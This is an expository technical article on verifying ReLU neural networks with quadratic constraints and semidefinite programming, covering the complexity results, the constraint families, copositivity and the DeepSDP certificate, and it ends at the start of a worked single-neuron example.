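# Quadratic constraints for ReLU networks: how they over-approximate the activation and when the bounds are tight

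## What does it mean to verify a ReLU network?

Neural network verification is the search for mathematical proofs about how a trained network behaves. A typical claim is that an image classifier gives the same label to a given photograph and to every image that differs from it by at most a stated amount in each pixel. Testing cannot prove this claim, because there are infinitely many such images. A failed attempt to fool the network cannot prove it either, because a stronger attack may succeed later, as Zhang (2020) points out in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*.

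The demand for proofs comes largely from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to alter the network's answer. Control engineering is another source. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system, such as that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The field now has a yearly competition in which the organisers run all the tools on standard hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

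Quadratic constraints are one way to construct such proofs. They replace each nonlinear unit with a few quadratic inequalities, and the resulting bounds are always valid but often loose.

### The network, the input set and the property

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer as a weight matrix, a bias vector and an activation function. The activation here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With $v$ for the network's input and $L$ hidden layers, the computation runs

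$$y^0 = v,\qquad x^k = W^k y^{k-1} + b^k,\qquad y^k = \max(0, x^k)\ \ (k=1,\dots,L),\qquad f(v) = W^{L+1}y^L + b^{L+1}.$$

Superscripts index the layers, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. Each entry of $x^k$ is the pre-activation of one neuron, its value before the ReLU, and the matching entry of $y^k$ is its post-activation. A neuron is active when its pre-activation is positive and inactive otherwise.

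Bollig gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three hidden neurons and no biases:

$$f(v_1,v_2) = \max(0,\,v_1-v_2) + \max(0,\,v_2) - \max(0,\,-v_2).$$

The last two terms add up to $v_2$ whatever its sign, so the network computes the larger of its two inputs.

A verification question also specifies an input set $\mathcal V$ and a property of the output. The set $\mathcal V$ contains every input the proof has to cover. It is usually a box around an image $\hat v$, containing all $v$ with $|v_i - \hat v_i| \le \epsilon$ in every pixel $i$. Another choice is the Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $\hat v$, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes. A classifier returns one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, so the property for an image of class $c$ is that $f_c(v)$ stays above every other score for every $v$ in $\mathcal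 V$.

### The worst margin

Both ingredients fit into a single optimisation problem. For each competing class $j$, the verifier looks for the input at which the correct class has the smallest lead:

$$m^\star = \min_{v\in\mathcal V}\ f_c(v) - f_j(v).$$

If $m^\star$ is positive for every $j$, no input in the set changes the label. If it is negative for some $j$, the minimising input is an adversarial example. With ten classes there are nine such problems. Each involves a network with a single output, because the difference of two scores is linear and, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes, can be merged into the last layer's weights.

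Some authors, including Zhang, instead ask for the smallest change to $\hat v$ that produces a wrong label. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that a solver for a fixed radius $\epsilon$ can find this change by binary search over $\epsilon$.

The format also covers properties that don't involve classes. For example, we can ask whether the maximum network's output stays below a threshold $t$ when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The margin is $t - f(v)$. The larger input is at most 1, so the worst margin is $t - 1$.

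### Pre-activation bounds and unstable neurons

The minimum is hard to find because each ReLU has a kink. Where every neuron stays on one side of its kink, the network is a linear function of the input, and linear programming (minimising a linear function under linear constraints) finds the worst margin quickly. A verifier therefore begins by working out which neurons can cross their kinks. For that it needs pre-activation bounds, numbers $l$ and $u$ such that the neuron's pre-activation $x$ satisfies $l \le x \le u$ for every input in $\mathcal V$.

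Interval arithmetic bounds the pre-activations with the least computation. It finds the lower bound of a weighted sum by setting each input with a positive weight to its lowest value and each input with a negative weight to its highest, and it finds the upper bound by doing the reverse. The first neuron of the maximum network has pre-activation $v_1 - v_2$, which on the unit box has lower bound 0 − 1 = −1 and upper bound 1 − 0 = 1. Tjeng and colleagues call such a neuron unstable because its bounds allow both signs, so the ReLU might act as the identity or as zero. The second neuron, with pre-activation $v_2$ between 0 and 1, is stably active, and the verifier can replace its ReLU with the identity. The third, with pre-activation $-v_2$ between −1 and 0, is stably inactive and always outputs zero.

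Whether a neuron is unstable depends on the input set as well as the weights. If $v_1$ is restricted to [0.6, 1] and $v_2$ to [0, 0.4], the first pre-activation lies between 0.2 and 1, so no unstable neurons remain. Tjeng and colleagues showed that a large fraction of the ReLUs in their networks were stable over the perturbations they studied.

Interval arithmetic gives the best possible bounds for the first layer when the input set is a box, because the inputs vary independently. This is no longer true in later layers, because the neurons of a hidden layer share inputs and interval arithmetic ignores the resulting dependence. Loose bounds in one layer also loosen those in the next. Linear programming gives tighter bounds but requires more computation.

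### Why exact answers are expensive

Each unstable neuron splits the problem into two cases, one for each side of the kink. The maximum network on the unit box has one unstable neuron, so the output is $v_1$ in the case where $v_1 \ge v_2$ and $v_2$ in the case where $v_1 \le v_2$. The maximum is 1 in both cases. A second unstable neuron would split each case again, so $n$ unstable neurons give up to $2^n$ linear programs. The collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues examined have 300 ReLUs each, and $2^{300}$ is about $10^{90}$. Many combinations never occur for any input, and good solvers rule out many others at once, but the worst case is still exponential.

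There is strong evidence that no algorithm avoids this in general. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether some allowed input leads to a specified kind of output is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. A fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

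Their argument translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each of the form "this or that or that", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then the expression

$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one of the three terms $q_i$ holds and 0 if none does. A network that sums this expression over $m$ clauses reaches $m$ exactly when all of them hold.

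A network's inputs range over a whole interval, so Katz and colleagues added a small sub-network meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) noticed that this sub-network also admits every value in between. They replaced it with $\max(0, \tfrac12 - v) + \max(0, v - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$, which is zero only at $v = 0$ and $v = 1$. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which requires a short proof of each "yes" answer. They used a list of which ReLUs are active, which leaves only a linear program to solve. An input vector would not suffice, because nobody had shown that its entries can be written with few enough digits. The problem is still NP-complete, and it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a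 fixed limit.

Deciding whether a bad input exists is in NP, so certifying that none exists is in co-NP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that several robustness questions for ReLU networks are co-NP-complete.

The search for a bad input remains NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers only four neurons wide, according to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026). In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied the basic problem of deciding whether a network's output is ever positive. They found that plain enumeration, whose running time is exponential in the input dimension, is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve 3-SAT.

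Approximation can be hard too. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the smallest harmful change, where $n$ is the number of neurons and perturbations are measured by the sum of the absolute changes. Any fast method must therefore be inexact on some networks, and it is useful to know which ones and by how much.

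### Over-approximation and false alarms

Fast methods replace the exact set of possible outputs with an over-approximation, a set that is easier to handle and contains every output the network can produce on $\mathcal V$, and possibly others. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, compare this set with the set of safe outputs. If the whole over-approximation is safe, the network is safe. If part of it is unsafe, the comparison is inconclusive, because the unsafe part may contain only points that no input in $\mathcal V$ reaches.

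Interval arithmetic supplies an example. On the unit box the three post-activations of the maximum network lie in [0, 1], [0, 1] and {0}. Adding the first two and subtracting the third puts the output in [0, 2], whereas the true range is [0, 1]. To reach 2, the first neuron would need $v_2 = 0$ and the second $v_2 = 1$ at the same time. For the property that the output stays below $t$, the consequences depend on $t$:

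| Threshold $t$ | True worst margin | Bound from intervals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | certified |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | false alarm |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 | real violation, e.g. at (1, 0) |

The bound is negative in both of the lower rows, and from the bound alone nobody could tell which of the two properties holds.

Minimising the margin over an enlarged set is a relaxation of the original problem. Enlarging the set cannot raise the minimum, so the relaxed value is a lower bound on $m^\star$. The difference between the two values is the relaxation gap, which is 1 in every row of the table. When the gap is zero, the relaxation is tight, or exact. Zhang calls a relaxation tight only if the relaxed problem also has a unique solution from which one can read off a worst-case input. An upper bound on $m^\star$ is easier to find, because the margin at any input in $\mathcal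 V$ is one, including an input found by an attack.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if it also settles every query, given enough time. Methods built on over-approximation are sound but usually incomplete, so they can raise false alarms, meaning that they fail to certify a property that holds. (Fazlyab and colleagues call this a false positive, while Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, call it a false negative because they count a certificate as the positive result.) Complete methods, such as those based on mixed-integer programming, raise no false alarms, but Tjeng and colleagues observe that these methods also leave some queries open under a time limit. Even when a method is mathematically sound, its software can contain bugs. According to *SoundnessBench* (2024), an input that violates a certified property is a sign of such a bug.

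### Convex sets and semidefinite programs

An enlarged set is useful only if minimising over it is easy, and the usual way to ensure this is to make the set convex. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Every local minimum of a linear function over a convex set is also a global minimum, so a solver that cannot improve its solution by a small step has found the best one. The graph of the ReLU is not convex because it contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint, (0, ½). Any convex set that covers the graph between those two points must include this midpoint, even though the ReLU maps 0 to 0.

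The convex sets that arise from quadratic constraints are sets of matrices. A symmetric matrix $A$ is positive semidefinite if $z^\top A z \ge 0$ for every vector $z$, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalue. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is positive semidefinite because its eigenvalues are 1 and 3. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is not, because $z = (1, -1)$ gives $z^\top A z = -2$.

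A semidefinite program minimises a linear function of a matrix's entries, subject to linear constraints on those entries and the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. Queen Mary University of London's *Semidefinite Programming* presents it as linear programming with positive semidefinite matrices in place of nonnegative vectors. Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996), in *Semidefinite Programming*, stress that the semidefinite requirement is convex, though nonlinear, so efficient algorithms can solve these programs. Semidefinite programs are linked to quadratic inequalities because an expression such as $y^2 - xy$, quadratic in $x$ and $y$, is linear in the entries of the matrix that lists the products $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$.

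## How do quadratic constraints describe a ReLU?

The smallest case is a single neuron with pre-activation $x$ and post-activation $y = \max(0, x)$. Three inequalities hold for every such pair:

$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge x,\qquad y(y-x)\le 0.$$

The first two hold because a maximum is at least as large as each of its arguments. The third holds because $y$ equals 0 or $x$, so one of the two factors is zero.

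Conversely, only points on the graph of the ReLU satisfy all three. The first two inequalities make $y$ and $y-x$ nonnegative, so their product is nonnegative, and the third inequality forces it to be zero. Hence $y=0$ or $y=x$. If $x$ is positive, $y\ge x$ rules out $y=0$, so $y=x$. If $x$ is negative, $y\ge 0$ rules out $y=x$, so $y=0$. If $x=0$, both options give $y=0$.

Taken alone, each inequality admits far more than the graph. The first admits the half-plane above the horizontal axis and the second the half-plane above the diagonal. Together these two admit every point on or above the graph. The third requires $y$ to lie between 0 and $x$, so at $x=2$ it admits every $y$ from 0 to 2, and at $x=-2$ every $y$ from −2 to 0. The result is a double wedge, two wedges that meet at the origin and fill the space between the lines $y=0$ and $y=x$. One test point per inequality shows that none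 of the three is superfluous:

| Point $(x,y)$ | $y\ge 0$ | $y\ge x$ | $y(y-x)\le 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, ½) | holds | fails | holds (−¼) |
| (−1, −½) | fails | holds | holds (−¼) |
| (0, ½) | holds | holds | fails (¼) |
| (1, 1), on the graph | holds | holds | holds (0) |

The third point is the midpoint of (−1, 0) and (1, 1), so every convex set that covers the graph contains it. The quadratic inequality can exclude it because the double wedge is not convex.

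*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) states the third condition as the equation $y^2 = xy$. This describes the same set of points, but the equation also gives the reverse inequality, $y(y-x)\ge 0$, so a proof can use either direction.

### Constraints as matrices

All three conditions fit one format. A quadratic constraint (QC) is an inequality

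$$\begin{bmatrix}x & y & 1\end{bmatrix} Q \begin{bmatrix}x\\ y\\ 1\end{bmatrix}\ \ge\ 0$$

with a fixed symmetric matrix $Q$ that holds for every input-output pair of the activation. For the ReLU, the matrices

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad \begin{bmatrix}0&0&-1\\0&0&1\\-1&1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad \begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-2&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

give $2y\ge 0$, $2(y-x)\ge 0$ and $2y(x-y)\ge 0$. With $n$ neurons, $x$ and $y$ become vectors of length $n$ and $Q$ has $2n+1$ rows and columns. The 1 at the end of the vector is there for the linear conditions. The usual definition in control theory omits it, as Fazlyab and colleagues point out, and without it every term has degree two, so $y\ge 0$ has no matrix.

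The sum of two valid inequalities is valid, and so is any nonnegative multiple of one. The valid matrices therefore form a convex cone, meaning a set that contains every sum of its members with nonnegative weights. These weights are called multipliers. With multipliers $\eta$, $\nu$ and $\lambda$ for the three conditions, one ReLU satisfies

$$\eta\, y + \nu\,(y-x) + \lambda\, y(x-y)\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for all } \eta,\nu\ge 0 \text{ and every real } \lambda.$$

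The multiplier $\lambda$ may be negative because $y(x-y)$ is exactly zero on the graph.

Every valid $Q$ marks out a region of the $(x,y)$ space, and the graph lies inside each of these regions. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that it lies inside their intersection:

$$\{(x,y): y=\max(0,x)\}\ \subseteq\ \bigcap_{Q\ \text{valid}} \{(x,y):\ w^\top Q\,w\ge 0\},\qquad\text{where } w=(x,y,1).$$

The same containment holds for any activation function and any family of valid matrices, and it makes the method sound. Adding matrices to the family can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. For the ReLU, the three matrices above are enough to reduce the intersection to the graph.

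Further constraints can still be useful, even if they exclude no new points, because a verifier combines the inequalities into a single weighted sum (by the S-procedure, the subject of the next section) instead of checking each one separately. This sum can admit points that the individual inequalities exclude. For example, with all three multipliers equal to 1, the sum at the excluded point (0, ½) is ½ + ½ − ¼ = ¾, so the combined inequality admits it. Adding a constraint makes new sums available, and some of them may give a better bound.

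### Sector bounds and slope restriction

The third inequality is an instance of an older idea. A function $\varphi$ lies in the sector $[\alpha,\beta]$ if

$$(\varphi(x)-\alpha x)(\varphi(x)-\beta x)\le 0\qquad\text{for all }x,$$

so that its graph stays between the lines $y=\alpha x$ and $y=\beta x$. Setting $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$ gives the double wedge. The identity, the zero function and the hyperbolic tangent all lie in this sector too. What distinguishes the ReLU is that its graph runs along the boundary of the sector and never enters the interior, and for this reason two linear inequalities are enough to complete the description.

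A sector bound constrains each point of the graph only relative to the origin, while slope restriction constrains every pair of points. A function is slope-restricted in $[\alpha,\beta]$ if every chord of its graph has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The function that equals $x$ for $0\le x\le 1$ and zero elsewhere lies in the sector $[0,1]$ but is not slope-restricted in $[0,1]$, because its chord from $(1,1)$ to $(1.1,0)$ has slope $-10$. The ReLU is slope-restricted in $[0,1]$, because a chord has slope 0 on the flat side, slope 1 on the rising side, and a slope between 0 and 1 when it crosses the kink.

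Both notions come from robust control, the branch of control theory that seeks guarantees for systems with partly unknown components. In its absolute stability problem, a linear system is in a feedback loop with one nonlinear component, and the engineer knows only that component's sector or slope bounds. A stability proof that uses only these bounds holds for every component that satisfies them. This generality is useful when the component is unknown, but a ReLU is known exactly, and using only its bounds discards information about it.

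Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared stability tests on a benchmark loop with an adjustable gain. A classical test based on the sector bound proves stability up to a gain of 0.651. Slope restriction raises this to 1.087, and no proof based on slopes alone can go further, because the identity function satisfies the slope restriction and makes the loop unstable at that gain. With constraints specific to the ReLU, applied jointly to 12 successive time steps, they proved stability up to a gain of about 181. The improvement comes from excluding the identity and functions like it. They also simulated the loop at a gain of 100 from 20 random starting states, and it returned to rest every time. Results from one loop are little evidence of how large the improvement typically is.

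*Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the ReLU constraints to sums over time, which suit recurrent networks. A feed-forward network has no time axis, so the constraints in the rest of this section apply to one evaluation of the network.

Smooth activations have no exact description of this kind, since their graphs do not follow the boundary of any sector. Fazlyab and colleagues use pre-activation bounds to narrow the sector. If the bounds are −1 and 1, the hyperbolic tangent lies in the sector [0.76, 1], because $\tanh(1)\approx 0.76$. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) fit quadratics to the graph directly. They sample points on and off the graph, then solve a small optimisation problem to find a quadratic that is positive at the points on the graph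 and negative at the others, with some violations allowed. Fitting the samples does not guarantee that the inequality holds on the whole graph, so they keep only the quadratics for which they find an algebraic proof that it does. For the ReLU, which already has an exact description, they skip the fitting and work on the links between neurons and on the pre-activation bounds.

### Coupling neurons that share an activation

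The constraints so far treat each neuron separately and ignore the fact that all neurons apply the same function. Take two neurons $i$ and $j$ with pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ and $(x_j,y_j)$. Both pairs lie on the same graph, so the chord between them has a slope from 0 to 1. If $x_i > x_j$, this means

$$0\ \le\ y_i-y_j\ \le\ x_i-x_j.$$

The first factor in the product below is then nonnegative and the second is nonpositive. If $x_i<x_j$ both signs flip, and if $x_i=x_j$ the outputs are equal and the product is zero. In every case

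$$(y_i-y_j)\bigl(y_i-y_j-(x_i-x_j)\bigr)\ \le\ 0.$$

For $x_i=1$ and $x_j=-1$, the outputs are 1 and 0, and the left-hand side is 1 · (1 − 2) = −1. The constraint can fail when the two neurons apply different functions. Suppose the first maps 1 to 0, as the zero function would, and the second maps ½ to ½, as the identity would. Each input-output pair lies in the double wedge, but the left-hand side is (−½)(−1) = ½.

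The paired neurons can be in different layers. Fazlyab and colleagues compare the network to a dynamical system in which the layer number corresponds to time and the same nonlinearity acts at each step, and they couple neurons across all layers. They expect this to help most in deep networks. However, the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of neurons, and a network with 300 ReLUs has 44,850 pairs.

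A short calculation shows where the coupling constraint comes from algebraically. Write $z_i = y_i - x_i$ for the amount by which a neuron's output exceeds its input. Both $y_i$ and $z_i$ are nonnegative, and their product is zero, because an active neuron has $z_i=0$ and an inactive one has $y_i=0$. Since $y_i-y_j-(x_i-x_j)=z_i-z_j$, the left-hand side of the coupling constraint is

$$(y_i-y_j)(z_i-z_j)\ =\ y_iz_i+y_jz_j-y_iz_j-y_jz_i\ =\ -(y_iz_j+y_jz_i).$$

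The coupling constraint therefore reduces to $y_iz_j+y_jz_i\ge 0$, whose left side is a sum of two products of nonnegative numbers. The slope constraint is redundant if a verifier already includes $y_iz_j\ge 0$ and $y_jz_i\ge 0$ as separate constraints, along with $y_iz_i=0$ for each neuron. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves this redundancy for slope-based constraints in general. The constraints $y_iy_j\ge 0$ and $z_iz_j\ge 0$ are also valid, but they don't follow from the slope constraint.

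### Neurons that are always on or always off

All the constraints above hold for every real pre-activation, but a limited input set can allow tighter ones. If the pre-activation bounds $l\le x\le u$ show that a neuron is always active, then $y=x$, so the multiplier $\nu$ on $y\ge x$ in the weighted sum may take either sign. If the neuron is always inactive, then $y=0$, so the multiplier $\eta$ on $y\ge 0$ may take either sign.

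If two neurons are always active, $y_i-y_j$ equals $x_i-x_j$, so the second factor of the coupling constraint is zero. If both are always inactive, the first factor is zero. In both cases the constraint holds with equality, so its multiplier can also take either sign. If one neuron is always active and the other always inactive, the constraint remains an inequality and its multiplier keeps its sign restriction.

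In the maximum network on the unit box, the second neuron is always active, so its $\nu$ is free to take either sign. The third is always inactive, so its $\eta$ is free. The first is unstable, so its $\nu$ and $\eta$ must both stay nonnegative. No two neurons are of the same type, so all the coupling multipliers must stay nonnegative too.

Pre-activation bounds also yield a constraint for unstable neurons. Because $x-l$ and $u-x$ are both nonnegative, so is their product:

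$$(x-l)(u-x)\ \ge\ 0.$$

For the first neuron of the maximum network, this gives $x^2\le 1$. Tighter bounds give a smaller region and may also show that more neurons are stable.

(Anyone implementing the local constraints from the formula that Fazlyab and colleagues print should check the block that multiplies $y$ with itself. It lacks the $\lambda$ term, which their formula for the global case contains.)

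### The complete set of homogeneous constraints

With so many valid constraints available, it is natural to ask for all of them. Vahedi Noori and colleagues answered this for homogeneous QCs, those without the constant 1, where a symmetric matrix $M$ with $2n$ rows has to satisfy

$$\begin{bmatrix}x\\y\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}\! M\begin{bmatrix}x\\y\end{bmatrix}\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{whenever } y=\max(0,x).$$

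Their method is to split the graph by activation pattern. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one, and let $r$ be the vector of absolute values of the pre-activations. An active neuron has $x_i=r_i$ and $y_i=r_i$, while an inactive one has $x_i=-r_i$ and $y_i=0$. In matrix form,

$$x=(2D-I)\,r,\qquad y=D\,r,\qquad r\ge 0.$$

As $r$ ranges over all nonnegative vectors, these equations trace out one cone, and the graph of $n$ ReLUs is the union of $2^n$ such cones. Substituting into the QC turns it into a condition on $r$ alone:

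$$r^\top N_D\, r\ \ge\ 0\ \ \text{for all } r\ge 0,\qquad\text{where}\quad N_D=\begin{bmatrix}2D-I\\D\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}\! M\begin{bmatrix}2D-I\\D\end{bmatrix}.$$

A symmetric matrix with this property is called copositive. This is a weaker requirement than positive semidefiniteness, which requires the inequality to hold for vectors with negative entries too. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is not positive semidefinite, but it is copositive because $r_1^2+4r_1r_2+r_2^2$ cannot be negative when $r_1$ and $r_2$ are nonnegative.

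The matrix $M$ defines a valid QC exactly when $N_D$ is copositive for all $2^n$ choices of $D$. If every $N_D$ is copositive, the inequality holds on every cone and therefore on the whole graph. If some $N_D$ is not copositive, there is a nonnegative $r$ for which $r^\top N_D r$ is negative, and the corresponding $x$ and $y$ are an input-output pair of the ReLU that violates the inequality.

For $n=1$ the theorem can be worked out by hand. Let $M$ have rows $(a,b)$ and $(b,c)$, so that the constraint reads $ax^2+2bxy+cy^2\ge 0$. For the active pattern, $D=1$ and $N_D=a+2b+c$. For the inactive pattern, $D=0$ and $N_D=a$. A single number is copositive when it is nonnegative, so the valid matrices are those with

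$$a\ge 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad a+2b+c\ge 0.$$

Rearranging the terms gives

$$ax^2+2bxy+cy^2\ =\ a\,(y-x)^2+(a+2b+c)\,y^2+2(a+b)\,y(x-y).$$

The first two terms are nonnegative everywhere in the plane, so they exclude no points. Only the last term can exclude points, and its coefficient may have either sign. For a single neuron, the complete set of homogeneous constraints is therefore equivalent to $y(y-x)=0$, whose solutions are all points on the lines $y=0$ and $y=x$.

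This excess arises because a homogeneous quadratic expression takes the same value at $(x,y)$ and $(-x,-y)$, so no such constraint can separate the graph from its mirror image through the origin, which is the graph of $\min(0,x)$. For one neuron, the graph and its mirror image together make up the two lines. Vahedi Noori and colleagues show that the mirror image is the only excess, stating as a theorem that only the ReLU and its mirrored version satisfy every constraint in the complete set. With a single neuron, however, the identity also satisfies them all, because it follows the ReLU for positive inputs and the mirror image for negative ones. The theorem holds for continuous functions of two or more neurons, which cannot switch in this way.

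Restoring the constant 1 removes the mirror image, because the constraint $y\ge 0$ can be used again. The derivation is almost the same, except that the constant acts as one more nonnegative entry of $r$, so there are still $2^n$ conditions, each on a matrix with one extra row and column.

### The cost of the complete set

The number of conditions doubles with every neuron, from 16 for four neurons to 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Each condition is also hard to check, because deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete. Vahedi Noori and colleagues instead require the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries, which guarantees copositivity and which a semidefinite program can handle. Every copositive matrix with up to four rows passes this test. With five or more rows, some copositive matrices fail it, so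 the program searches only part of the complete set, and it still has $2^n$ semidefinite conditions.

A practical alternative is to keep $y_iz_i=0$ for each neuron and require the pairwise products of the nonnegative quantities $y_i$ and $z_i$ to be nonnegative. Ten neurons have 20 such quantities and 190 pairs, so the number of constraints grows with the square of $n$ rather than exponentially. Including the constant 1 among the quantities also gives the linear constraints $y_i\ge 0$ and $y_i\ge x_i$. This smaller family leaves out some valid constraints. In a feedback loop with four ReLUs, Vahedi Noori and colleagues could prove stability up to a gain of about 0.70 with the smaller family and about 1.10 with the complete set. Testing 20 gains took similar times, 17.5 and 22.1 seconds respectively, but four neurons are too few to show much of the exponential growth. *Discrete-Time Stability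 Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) builds its constraints across time from a simpler class and leaves the complete one to future work.

A compromise between these two options is to couple neurons in small blocks, as Khalife and colleagues do for ReLU networks. If each block uses the complete set, 100 neurons in a single block would need $2^{100}$ copositivity conditions, whereas 25 blocks of four need 400. For homogeneous constraints, each condition in these smaller blocks is also small enough for the semidefinite test to be exact. However, the program loses the constraints linking neurons in different blocks.

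## How do the constraints produce a bound on the output?

The constraints describe what each ReLU can do. To bound the whole network's output, a verifier combines them using the S-procedure, a method from control theory that derives one quadratic inequality from a weighted sum of others.

### The S-procedure

Suppose that $q_0, q_1,\dots,q_k$ are quadratic functions of a vector $z$, and that the goal is to prove $q_0(z)\ge 0$ at every $z$ where $q_1(z),\dots,q_k(z)$ are all nonnegative. De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty (2021), in *A fresh geometrical look at the general S-procedure*, state the method as a search for multipliers $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_k\ge 0$ such that

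$$q_0(z)-\sum_{i=1}^k \tau_i\,q_i(z)\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for all } z.$$

With such multipliers, $q_0(z)$ is nonnegative at any $z$ where the known inequalities hold, because it is at least as large as a sum of nonnegative numbers.

The new condition is easier to check than the original because it requires a single quadratic function to be nonnegative on the whole space, rather than on a region with a complicated boundary. A quadratic function can be written as $w^\top R\,w$ with $w=(z,1)$, and it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when $R$ is positive semidefinite. The entries of $R$ depend linearly on the multipliers, so a semidefinite program can search for multipliers that make $R$ positive semidefinite.

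According to *On the S-procedure and some variants* (Derinkuyu and Pınar, 2006), Lur'e and Postnikov used the S-procedure in 1944 without a theoretical justification. Yakubovich and his students supplied one in 1971. The S stands for stability, which control engineers were trying to prove.

### One matrix each for input, activations and output

Fazlyab and colleagues applied the S-procedure to neural networks and called the resulting program DeepSDP. For one hidden layer, the network is

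$$x=W^1v+b^1,\qquad y=\max(0,x),\qquad f(v)=W^2y+b^2,$$

and the certificate combines three quadratic expressions.

The first constraint describes the input set $\mathcal V$ through a matrix $P$ such that $(v,1)^\top P\,(v,1)\ge 0$ for every $v$ in $\mathcal V$. If $\mathcal V$ is a box with $\underline v_i\le v_i\le \overline v_i$, each product $(v_i-\underline v_i)(\overline v_i-v_i)$ is nonnegative on the box, and $P$ represents the sum of these products weighted by multipliers $\gamma_i\ge 0$. A Euclidean ball needs only one inequality, $\epsilon^2-\|v-\hat v\|^2\ge 0$, and one multiplier.

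The second expression describes the activations. Its matrix $Q$ is the weighted sum of ReLU constraints from the previous section, so $(x,y,1)^\top Q\,(x,y,1)\ge 0$ on the graph.

The third is the property to prove, written as $(v,f(v),1)^\top S\,(v,f(v),1)\le 0$. For the claim that $c^\top f(v)\le d$, the matrix $S$ is chosen so that the left side equals $2(c^\top f(v)-d)$.

These expressions involve three different vectors, but each vector is a linear function of $w=(v,y,1)$:

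$$\begin{bmatrix}v\\1\end{bmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}I&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}}_{E_{\rm in}}w,\qquad
\begin{bmatrix}x\\y\\1\end{bmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}W^1&0&b^1\\0&I&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}}_{E_{\rm mid}}w,\qquad
\begin{bmatrix}v\\f(v)\\1\end{bmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}I&0&0\\0&W^2&b^2\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}}_{E_{\rm out}}w.$$

With $M_{\rm in}=E_{\rm in}^\top P E_{\rm in}$, $M_{\rm mid}=E_{\rm mid}^\top Q E_{\rm mid}$ and $M_{\rm out}=E_{\rm out}^\top S E_{\rm out}$, the DeepSDP condition is

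$$M_{\rm in}+M_{\rm mid}+M_{\rm out}\ \preceq\ 0,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means negative semidefinite, that is, having no positive eigenvalue.

The proof that this condition implies the property is short. Take any $v$ in $\mathcal V$, compute the network's true post-activations $y$, and form $w=(v,y,1)$. The matrix inequality gives

$$w^\top M_{\rm in}w+w^\top M_{\rm mid}w+w^\top M_{\rm out}w\ \le\ 0.$$

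The first term is nonnegative because $v$ lies in the input set, and the second is nonnegative because $(x,y)$ lies on the graph of the ReLU. The third term must therefore be at most zero, which is the property to be proved.

The weights and biases are known, so the unknowns are the multipliers in $P$ and $Q$, which enter linearly. The threshold $d$ also enters linearly, so a solver can treat it as another unknown and find the smallest bound that follows from the constraints. For a classifier, the quantity to bound is $f_j(v)-f_c(v)$, and a negative $d$ proves that class $j$ never scores higher than the correct class $c$.

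### One neuron by hand

A simple example is a single neuron whose pre-activation $x$ is the input itself and ranges over $[-1,3]$. We want an upper bound on $y-0.75x$, where $y=\max(0,x)$ is the neuron's output. This quantity equals $-0.75x$ for negative $x$ and $0.25x$ for positive $x$, so its true maximum is 0.75, reached at both $x=-1$ and $x=3$.

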